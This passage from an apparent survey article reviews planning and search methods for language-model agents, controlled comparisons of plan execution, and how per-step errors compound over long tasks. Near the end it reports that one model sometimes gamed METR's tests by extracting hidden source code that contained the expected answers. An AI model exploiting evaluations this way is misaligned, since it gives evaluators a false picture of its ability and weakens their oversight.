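1. FLARE moves through the part of the tree it has already explored. At each state it picks the action with the highest value of *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*√(log *N*(*s*)/(*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1)). *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that took this action, *N*(*s*) counts visits to the state, *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often simulations took the action, and *c* is 1.4.
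2. On reaching an unexplored state, it asks a language model to propose up to eight actions.
3. A language model scores the whole simulated path, which is at most three moves long, by comparing it with other sampled paths. If the path closely resembles one with a known score, FLARE reuses that score.
4. FLARE adds the score to the average *Q* of every action on the path.

The square-root term favours actions that simulations have seldom tried. Suppose a state has had eight visits. An action that averages 0.5 over five visits scores 0.5 + 0.82 = 1.32, while one that returned 0.2 on its only visit scores 0.2 + 1.43 = 1.63. The next simulation therefore takes the second action, in case its poor first result was bad luck.

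After 16 simulations, the agent takes whichever first action has the highest *Q* and starts a new search from the resulting state, so a mistaken estimate commits it to only one step. The next table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over four models and two agent frameworks.

| Strategy | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
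| Two-move lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

These results partly address the objection that the diagnosis of traps relied on an 8-billion-parameter model. On CWQ, FLARE raised that model's score by 11.2 points in one framework and 8.1 in the other, and it raised GPT-4o's score by more, 15.4 and 10.2 points. However, none of the four models was a thinking model.

### Tree of Thoughts and Language Agent Tree Search

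FLARE builds on two search methods from 2023. In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the model writes partial solutions, which make up the tree. The best-known test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. A model that begins with 4 + 9 = 13 is left with 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24.

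Tree of Thoughts tested search on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. At each of the three steps, GPT-4 proposed several next equations. A separate prompt asked it to rate each candidate three times, judging whether reaching 24 with the remaining numbers was sure, possible or impossible, and the search kept the best five. This solved 74 per cent of 100 hard puzzles, while a single chain of thought solved 4 per cent. About 60 per cent of the chains had failed after their first equation. Keeping only one candidate at each step still solved 45 per cent, so proposing and judging alternatives accounted for much of the gain.

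Yao and colleagues added backtracking for 5-by-5 crosswords. The model filled in the most promising word, then judged whether every remaining clue still had a possible answer. If one didn't, the search returned to the previous state and tried another word. The method got 60 per cent of words right, against 20 per cent without backtracking and under 16 per cent for a chain of thought. The weak point was the model's judgement. The model sometimes mistook a rare word such as "agend" for a misspelling and rejected a correct grid, so the search abandoned the right branch.

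Tree of Thoughts uses only the model's own knowledge. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, turned a ReAct agent's run into a tree whose branches contain real actions and observations. The method selects a promising state, tries five next actions from it, scores the results and follows the best branch to the end. If that branch fails, it lowers the scores along the path and has the model write a critique for later attempts. The score of a state is

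*V*(*s*) = λ · LM(*s*) + (1 − λ) · SC(*s*),

where LM is the model's own rating, made after it has read the observation, and SC measures how often repeated samples produced the same action. The weight λ was 0.5 for questions and 0.8 for programming and shopping.

With GPT-3.5, Zhou and colleagues' tree search answered 63 per cent of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 32 per cent for ReAct. But the agent received feedback on whether each final answer was right, so the search could keep trying until it succeeded. An ordinary user's agent does not get this feedback. The comparison methods received the same feedback, and ReAct with the best of many attempts reached only 38 per cent, so the tree search did add something. Without the model's ratings, the tree search's score fell to 37 per cent. On 50 WebShop tasks, the gain over ReAct was smaller, from 28 to 38 per cent.

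### The price, and the need to simulate or undo

If every state offers eight actions, looking three moves ahead means examining 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 partial paths. FLARE samples paths instead, but it can still need up to 32 model calls for each real action, because it runs 16 simulations and each can use one call to propose actions and another to score the path. A greedy agent may need only one or two calls per action.

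The costs in tokens vary widely:

- With Llama 3.1 8B, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per question and reached 74.9 per cent averaged over the three question sets, compared with 64.1 for greedy choice. Removing the limit on proposed actions cut accuracy to 69.5 per cent, and matching the original accuracy without the limit took 61,000 tokens.
- Tree of Thoughts cost $0.74 per Game of 24 puzzle at 2023 prices. Sampling 100 chains of thought cost $0.47, and at least one of them was correct on 49 per cent of puzzles. The token counts that Yao and colleagues list imply only about half the stated $0.74, so one of those figures may be wrong.
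- Language Agent Tree Search used about 173,000 tokens for each HotpotQA question it solved. That is some 18 times the 9,800 per question that the authors of ReWOO measured for ReAct with the same family of model.

Simple tasks rarely justify the extra computation that search requires. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 86 to 90 per cent. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that explicit search alone does not guarantee recovery from errors.

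Search also requires some way to find out what an action would do. A knowledge graph records where each link leads, but an agent on an unfamiliar website has no such record, and the page may change between visits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments leave out random outcomes and hidden information. Language Agent Tree Search avoids the need for a simulator by taking real actions and then returning to an earlier state. For a Wikipedia search, restoring the earlier text is enough. But an agent can't unsend an email or count on reversing a payment, so it would have to choose such steps without trying them.

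A model can sometimes learn to predict the consequences instead. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on game records until it could reliably update a chess position, list the legal moves and estimate their value. Combined with tree search, and without using a chess program, the model played at grandmaster level while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. Few of the settings in which companies use agents have fixed rules or an enormous supply of recorded positions, as chess does.

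### Whether thinking models already compare outcomes

The greedy model may describe an agent that thinks briefly before each action. A thinking model can write thousands of words first and could compare several possible futures in that text. Schultz and colleagues showed that this is possible in principle by training a model on search trees written out as text. The model explored and compared lines of play within a single call, and it played better when allowed a larger search.

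One result in Wang and colleagues' paper also weakens their claim that long tasks require explicit search. On 200 ALFWorld tasks, ReAct succeeded in 61.3 per cent and ReAct with FLARE in 77.8 per cent. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4 per cent without any search, which is less than one task in 200 behind ReAct with FLARE.

The most direct evidence comes from *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). They had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board and studied 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves and replies the model had considered. On average the models looked 1.8 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, compared with four to six for people in earlier research. Models that considered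 more first moves won more often, and once the analysis accounted for this, looking deeper made no measurable difference.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each chosen move from its tree, using two formulas. The first scored each candidate move only by the position immediately after it, and the second worked backwards from the deepest positions the model had considered. The first formula predicted better for every model. When the two disagreed, only the first was right on 1,236 turns, and only the second on 512. The first formula is essentially the greedy policy, applied to moves the model had already listed.

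They also edited the reasoning of three models and let each choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 per cent of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs on the move and its immediate consequences cut this to between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent, and restoring the deeper analysis lowered it by at most another 2.1 points. The models wrote out longer lines of play but seemed to make little use of them. However, the restored paragraphs may already have contained conclusions from the deeper analysis, which would make that analysis look less useful than it was. The study also covers only one game and leaves out leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

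*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similarly short planning horizon, based on experiments that estimate the final answer from a model's internal activity as it reasons. On tasks with several dependent steps, these estimates were close to random at the start, and even on simpler tasks they settled only near the end. This suggests that the models do not have a detailed plan before they begin writing, though they may work one out as they write.

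Planning puzzles provide the strongest counter-evidence. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models with no tools 360 new tasks in PDDL, the formal planning language, and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best of three specialised planning programs, which search systematically, solved 234. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, which requires a model to keep track of the consequences of every action without any observation to correct it.

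These results do not show that the models compared outcomes before choosing a move, because a fixed recipe can solve some of the puzzles. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks. Puzzles where a wrong move cannot be undone test lookahead better, and Gemini's results on these were mixed. In Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner is stuck, Gemini solved 15 of 45 tasks and the best planning program solved 22. In Floortile, where robots cannot step back onto tiles they have painted, Gemini solved 25 and the best program solved 21. The programs needed one processor core and often only seconds per task, while the models needed large clusters of graphics processors.

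Researchers have also tried adding lookahead to thinking models. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) argues that these models commit to a line of reasoning without evaluating the alternatives. Its method pauses the model after each step and estimates which continuation is most promising. Other experiments test search without extended thinking. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) reports tests on Qwen3-32B with the model's reasoning mode switched off, because reasoning would have used up much of the token budget. Such tests don't show whether tree search would improve an agent that already thinks at length before each action.

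## How the designs compare when tested side by side

The studies described so far each used their own models, prompts and step limits, so a ReAct score from one is hard to compare with a tree-search score from another. Two large comparisons from 2026 kept those things fixed and changed only how the agent organised its steps. One tested whether an agent should plan everything at once, and the other tested whether agents carry out the plans they write.

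### A complete plan against one step at a time

Otani and colleagues gave both designs almost the same prompt. One version told the model to generate the entire plan, and the other told it to generate one action at a time. Both included the same tool descriptions and the same ten worked examples, which the harness picked for their similarity to the question. The harness ran the plan's calls itself and replanned only after a call failed.

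The comparison used about 3,000 questions. Some needed chains of lookups in a knowledge base (KQA Pro, GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ), and the rest were bundles of one to five HotpotQA questions. Of the four models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B answer without long reasoning, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash are thinking models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over three runs, with the full-plan result first and the step-by-step agent's result second.

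| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 90.8 / 87.0 |
| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 84.5 / 69.1 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 81.5 / 79.9 |
| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 74.9 / 57.7 |
| HotpotQA bundles | 57.2 / 60.4 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 54.5 / 51.9 |

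The full plan scored higher in 11 of the 20 pairs, and most gaps were under three points. The large gaps went in both directions. Qwen scored almost ten points higher working step by step on the HotpotQA bundles, where the agent searches ordinary text and can't predict what it will find. Gemini scored 15 to 17 points lower step by step on GrailQA and GraphQ, apparently because it got stuck. On GraphQ it made the same call with the same arguments at least twice in 36 per cent of questions, and never did so with a full plan. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write a whole new plan pushes the model to change its approach, while choosing only the next step makes it easier to try the same approach again. Repetition didn't always lower accuracy. GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 40 per cent of the HotpotQA bundles when it worked step by step and in 6 per cent with a full plan, yet its scores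 were about the same.

Otani and colleagues found little evidence that step-by-step agents handle long chains of dependent calls (depth) or many parallel branches (breadth) better than full-plan agents. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a question changes the odds of a correct answer. Depth and breadth hurt both designs. For GPT-4.1-mini on KQA Pro, an increase of one standard deviation in depth multiplied the full-plan agent's odds of success by about 0.52. Of 24 estimates of whether step-by-step work changed the effect of depth or breadth, 17 were indistinguishable from zero, and six of the other seven favored the full-plan agent.

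They also made the tools harder to use. Calls had to use exact field names, where slightly wrong ones were normally accepted, and a search returned one document instead of ten. With most models, both designs lost similar amounts of accuracy. Gemini was again the exception, losing 19 points on the HotpotQA bundles when it worked step by step and 6.5 with a full plan.

The step-by-step agents read between 1.3 and 4.7 times as much input as the agents with a full plan, and usually two to three times as much. A full plan saved the most input on KQA Pro, whose 27 tool descriptions go into every prompt. Three of the four models wrote more output with a full plan. Otani and colleagues state that both thinking models saved output, but their table shows this only for GPT-5-mini. Providers usually charge more for output than for input, so the extra output reduces the money saved.

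Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks with stable tools, and say that working one step at a time may still be better for exploration. This limit matters because the logic of a knowledge-base question is fixed before the agent starts. For example, answering "Which company has more employees?" takes the same four steps whatever the lookups return. Chen and colleagues likewise say in their survey of long tasks that a plan written at the start is efficient as long as the environment is predictable enough for the plan to keep working.

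### Plans that agents write and then ignore

In those tests the harness executed the plan, so the model couldn't deviate from it. Other agents, like Codex with its task list, keep the plan only as text in the context, and the model decides at each step whether to follow it.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents follow their own plans. It tested three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B) on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified, 204 WebArena tasks and 1,341 browsing tasks from Mind2Web. Each model wrote a plan, then worked through the task in a ReAct loop with the plan in its context. A rule-based program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions and counted the plan as followed if every step it could match appeared in the right order. Extra actions didn't count against the agent, so if the plan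 was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine, the agent could look at two countertops first. The table shows the percentage of runs that followed their plan.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

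The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three benchmarks, but this leaves out Gemma's 12 per cent on SWE-bench. Oota and colleagues attribute the higher rates on WebArena to its shorter plans, but in their table those plans averaged five to seven steps, no shorter than the ones for SWE-bench.

Longer plans did much worse. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek followed 73 per cent of plans with fewer than four steps, 39 per cent of those with four or five, 31 per cent with six or seven, and 10 per cent with eight to ten. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, because one missing step fails the whole plan and longer plans have more steps to miss. Plans that split the task into subgoals did worst on ALFWorld, at 11 per cent or less, but they were also about twice as long as the simple lists.

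The exact rates are not very reliable. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.35. The program's agreement with them was 0.31 and 0.34. Even people find it hard to tell whether a wandering run followed its plan. The trend with length is more reliable than any single percentage because it appears with every model.

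An agent that leaves its plan isn't always making a mistake. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of a programming agent whose instructions contained a standard plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, validate the patch. They scored each run as

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, and order is the share whose first appearance is in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits covers two of four phases in the right order, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which seems sensible.

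Liu and colleagues found that removing the text of the plan lowered the success rate of all four models they tested, and repeating it every five steps raised the rate for all four. Dropping a single phase from the plan did more harm than dropping the whole plan. For DeepSeek-R1, much of that harm came from malformed tool calls, which it began writing in 349 runs when the reproduction phase was missing. Their plan was a workflow that people had refined over years. In Oota and colleagues' tests, the models wrote the plans themselves, and these made little difference. Having the plan in its context raised DeepSeek's score from 44 to 48 per cent on ALFWorld and lowered it from 38.4 to 36 per cent on SWE-bench.

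### What a harness gains by enforcing the plan

Oota and colleagues then built four executors, each of which makes the agent work in a particular way. Three enforce designs from the earlier sections: a fixed plan (predefined), a plan revised after each step (sequential), and a lead model with workers (hierarchical). The fourth, search, writes up to four alternative plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a model pick the best run without access to the benchmark's results. The table gives DeepSeek's success rates when one executor handled every task in a benchmark.

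| Benchmark | ReAct | ReAct with plan as text | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |

The main result in the abstract is a rise from 48 to 92 per cent on ALFWorld, but this compares one ReAct run with a search executor that averaged more than three attempts per game. Hierarchical execution, which makes one attempt, still had a large gain of 36 points, but it used more tokens than ReAct. The ReAct baseline was also weak. It received only the task description, with no worked examples, and every agent was limited to 24 steps. Yao and colleagues' best ReAct prompt had won 71 per cent of ALFWorld games with a 2022 model.

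Elsewhere the gains were smaller or absent. On WebArena, a fixed plan and a sequential one both did worse than plain ReAct, and on Mind2Web no design beat it. On SWE-bench, the best of four executors beat plain ReAct by about six points, but it was picked after the results were in, which slightly overstates the gain. The two weaker models gained more. The hierarchical executor raised Qwen's score on SWE-bench from 17.9 to 33 per cent and Gemma's from 12.7 to 29.

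To find out how much of the search executor's lead came from extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran ReAct three times per task and had the same judge pick one of the runs. They also counted how often at least one of the three runs succeeded, which is the score a perfect judge would have reached.

| Benchmark and model | ReAct once | Three runs, judge picks | Three runs, any succeeds | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
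| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 29.6 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 57.7 |

On SWE-bench, running ReAct three times worked as well as search. On the other two benchmarks, search still did better, probably because its competing plans lead the agent to try different approaches, while repeated ReAct runs tend to make the same mistakes.

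### Choosing the right design for each task

No executor performed best in every comparison, which suggests matching the design to the task. Oota and colleagues calculated an upper limit for this approach by counting a task as solved if any of the four executors solved it. For DeepSeek on SWE-bench, the limit was 55.2 per cent, compared with 44.2 per cent for the best single executor.

The limit is misleading because it also counts lucky successes. A method that succeeded at random on half its attempts would appear to succeed on 94 per cent of tasks if it got credit for the best of four. Oota and colleagues therefore ran the best single executor three times on every task and again counted any success. With this method, DeepSeek's hierarchical executor reached 53.8 per cent on SWE-bench. Across all the benchmarks and models in this test, the remaining gap to the limit in whole-task success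 was between −2.5 and +2.7 points, so retrying gave nearly all the apparent benefit of matching designs to tasks. The comparison does not hold the number of runs equal, however, and three tries took about ten runs where search was the best executor.

The models were also poor at picking a design. When DeepSeek chose the executor for each ALFWorld game, it won 72.1 per cent of games, compared with the 91.8 per cent it would have won by always using search. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the overall proportions. The real choices scored between 2.5 points below and 0.9 points above the shuffled ones, and no difference was statistically reliable. More reasoning before the choice didn't consistently help. Showing the model examples of tasks paired with suitable designs usually improved results, by as much as 15.6 points on ALFWorld but by under six points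 on the other benchmarks.

The quality of a plan, as rated by a model, also did little to predict whether the run succeeded. The model scored each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 without seeing the run, and the correlation between score and success was never above 0.18. DeepSeek's plans for plain ReAct and for the sequential executor both averaged 2.84, but the success rates were 48 and 64 per cent. Most plans scored close to the maximum, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores vary so little. The result is therefore weak evidence that plan quality is unimportant, but better evidence that a model can't tell whether a plan will work by reading it.

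The two comparisons are more consistent than they first appear. In Otani and colleagues' tests, a complete plan did as well as step-by-step work when the harness ran the plan and replaced it after a failure. In Oota and colleagues' tests, a complete plan with no replacement did worse than ReAct on WebArena, where pages repeatedly differ from what the agent expects. Enforcing a plan is worthwhile when the plan is likely to stay right or the harness can change it.

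### Tests on newer models

In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. They recorded whether each run succeeded and whether it contained an invalid tool call, such as one that uses a customer's identifier before the agent has looked it up. They used 200 tasks from BFCL, which tests sequences of function calls, and 200 from ToolSandbox, in which calls change a simulated system. The table gives percentages of runs.

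| Agent | BFCL: succeeded | BFCL: no invalid call | ToolSandbox: succeeded | ToolSandbox: no invalid call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 61 | 69 | 59 | 74 |
| Plan written but not enforced | 78 | 78 | 61 | 82 |
| ReAct told to follow the plan | 94 | 47 | 69 | 48 |
| Same, after a model checks the plan | 94 | 94 | 63 | 94 |

Following a plan raised success by 33 points on BFCL, far more than Oota and colleagues gained by putting a plan in the context. The operations needed for BFCL tasks are mostly specified in advance, so a plan stays valid. An unchecked plan also led to more invalid calls, though the agent often recovered from them. With the weaker Llama 4, 190 of 200 BFCL runs contained an invalid call, and 138 of those still succeeded. A rejected call does no harm in a test environment, but the wrong sequence of calls might cause harm in a payment system.

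Checking the plan first gave no consistent advantage on τ³-bench, where the agent serves simulated airline and shop customers. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that the customers' replies make plans out of date, though they didn't test this. In a separate test on the same tasks, one verifier added about 40,000 tokens and three minutes per task but left the share of fully valid runs almost unchanged.

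*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in any of these comparisons, to control a simulated robot arm. The model finished 39 of 60 runs when it planned as it went and 37 when a separate call first split the task into subtasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The separate plan made runs about a fifth longer. Planning ahead did help when the model could send several movements at once, such as approach, grasp and retreat, without looking in between. It then finished 54 runs instead of 50 and took 28 per cent less time.

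Results with weaker models depend on training and on the form of the plan. In *HiPER* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters won 8.3 per cent of ALFWorld games with ReAct prompting and 2.9 per cent when told to plan and execute. After reinforcement learning, planning led by 4 to 13 points, depending on the training method. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested three models on WebArena and found that how much a plan helped depended on the model and on how the plan was written.

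There is little evidence on long, open-ended work. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) gave GPT 5.3 Codex coding tasks that grow over many rounds, with and without an instruction to plan first, and the results were mixed. The planning prompt also asked for clean, refactored code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

The controlled comparisons leave out much of what companies now use agents for. Otani and colleagues stopped their agents at 30 tool calls and Oota and colleagues at 24 steps, while a coding agent can make hundreds of calls on one request. None of these studies used a leading model to compare an enforced plan with a step-by-step loop on a task lasting hours, or on a research question whose steps become clear only as the answers come in. None gave the competing designs equal budgets in money, with cached input counted at its discounted price. None measured the harm done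 by a wrong step that can't be undone, which is when committing to a whole plan in advance is riskiest.

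## How small error rates multiply over many steps

An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right and never recovers from a mistake would finish 79 per cent of 24-step tasks but only 5 per cent of 300-step tasks. This arithmetic is behind the common claim that agents can't be trusted with long tasks.

### The basic formula

Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. Suppose also that success at one step has no effect on the next, and that any mistake ruins the task. Two steps both succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and all of them succeed with probability

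P(success) = *p*ⁿ.

To find the longest task the agent can do with success rate *s*, set *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and take logarithms. The length is

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length done half the time | Length done 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
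| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that the success rate over *n* steps can't exceed e^(−ε*n*), where ε = 1 − *p* is the error rate per step, and that it comes very close to this bound when ε is small. An agent that errs once in 100 steps therefore completes about 37 per cent of 100-step tasks, and one that errs once in 1,000 steps completes about the same share of 1,000-step tasks.

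The table also shows that small gains in step accuracy can make a large difference. Raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts the error rate to a tenth, so the agent can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests of short tasks therefore make progress look slower than it is. To go from 64 steps to 128 at a 50 per cent success rate, a model has to raise its step accuracy from 98.9 to 99.5 per cent. The next doubling, to 256 steps, takes only another 0.3 points.

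They also measured how many steps models could manage in one answer. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, named some of the words, and asked for the sum of their numbers. With at least 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be 99.99 per cent and Gemini's 99.81, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would let GPT-5 add 18 times as many numbers. These 2025 models reasoned before answering, so they may have corrected some of their mistakes.

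### LeCun's argument

The formula became famous as an argument against language models in general. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and bases each on the text so far. LeCun argued that every token has some probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens would then stay correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer grows. At an error rate of one token in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 37 per cent of the time.

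Thinking models now write thousands of tokens before giving a correct answer, so either *e* is extremely small or the argument is incomplete. Sinha and colleagues point to the assumptions that step accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, both of which they adopt from LeCun for their own derivation.

The most common objection to multiplying error rates is that it assumes mistakes are permanent. An agent that gets a database field's name wrong can see the error and correct the name, losing only one step. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) labelled the steps in 1,000 runs of 200 tasks and found wrong steps in successful runs as well as in failed ones. Failed runs had a higher proportion of wrong steps. The paper attributes this to local mistakes accumulating, but harder tasks would also produce both more wrong steps and more failures. Rezaeian and colleagues similarly found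 that Llama 4 usually succeeded even in runs with an invalid tool call.

Another reply is that errors in many steps don't affect the result. An agent might open a page it doesn't need or run the same search twice without affecting the answer. If only *m* of the *n* steps are critical, the probability of success is *p*ᵐ. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a 100-step task with 20 critical steps then succeeds 82 per cent of the time, instead of 37 per cent.

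LeCun's defenders could answer that *e* should count only errors that are harmful and never repaired. The formula still holds if those errors are equally likely at every token, but it no longer shows that the models are doomed. The size of *e* then has to be measured, and better training or checks can reduce it.

### Adding repair to the formula

Repair fits into the model with one more number. Let *c* be the share of errors that the agent, or something checking its work, catches and fixes before they do any harm. A step does lasting damage only if it goes wrong, with probability 1 − *p*, and the error also escapes, with probability 1 − *c*. Success over *n* steps becomes

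P(success) = (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.99 and repairs a fraction *c* = 0.9 of its errors, its rate of unrepaired errors is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per step. It still makes a mistake every 100 steps on average, but it succeeds as often as an agent with 99.9 per cent accuracy per step and no repair.

| Share of errors caught | Damaging errors per 1,000 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length done half the time |
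|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 5 | 61% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 0.1 | 99% | 6,931 steps |

The values of *c* are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The formula also assumes that every error is equally easy to catch and that every repair succeeds and takes no extra work. Wrongly naming Microsoft as Instagram's owner is much harder to catch than misspelling a field name, so a realistic *c* would depend on the task and the checks available.

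If the same checker, which catches 90 per cent of errors, also wrongly changes one good step in every 100 into a bad one, the chance of a sound step is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9891. That is slightly lower than without any checking, and success over 100 steps falls to 33 per cent. When mistakes are rare, a checker reviews far more good steps than bad ones, so even a few false alarms can cancel its benefit.

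### Time horizons

The best-known data on how success falls with length come from METR's time horizons, which measure length in human working time instead of steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) introduced them, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records their times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. An agent usually works several times faster than a person, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent runs for ten hours.

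The horizon has grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled about every seven months, and the latest estimate is every 3.6 months.

| Model | Measured | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | not given here |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | not given here |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
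| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one work week | not given here |

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the two Claude figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Faisal (2026) gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra and the 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays reporting by The Information. If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, the rise from GPT-5's horizon to a 40-hour week would mean that GPT-6 Astra makes damaging errors about 17 times less often than GPT-5.

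By May 2026 the strongest models were finishing nearly every task METR had, and METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. The estimates also depend on how cheating is counted. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited the tests, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimates 11.3 hours when it counts such attempts as failures, but counting them as successes would give more than 270 hours.

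METR revised its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported results for public models. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. We would expect this from the repair formula, because an agent can run a program to find its coding errors but has no comparable test for a research idea. That explanation isn't proven, since models also get more training on work that software can check.

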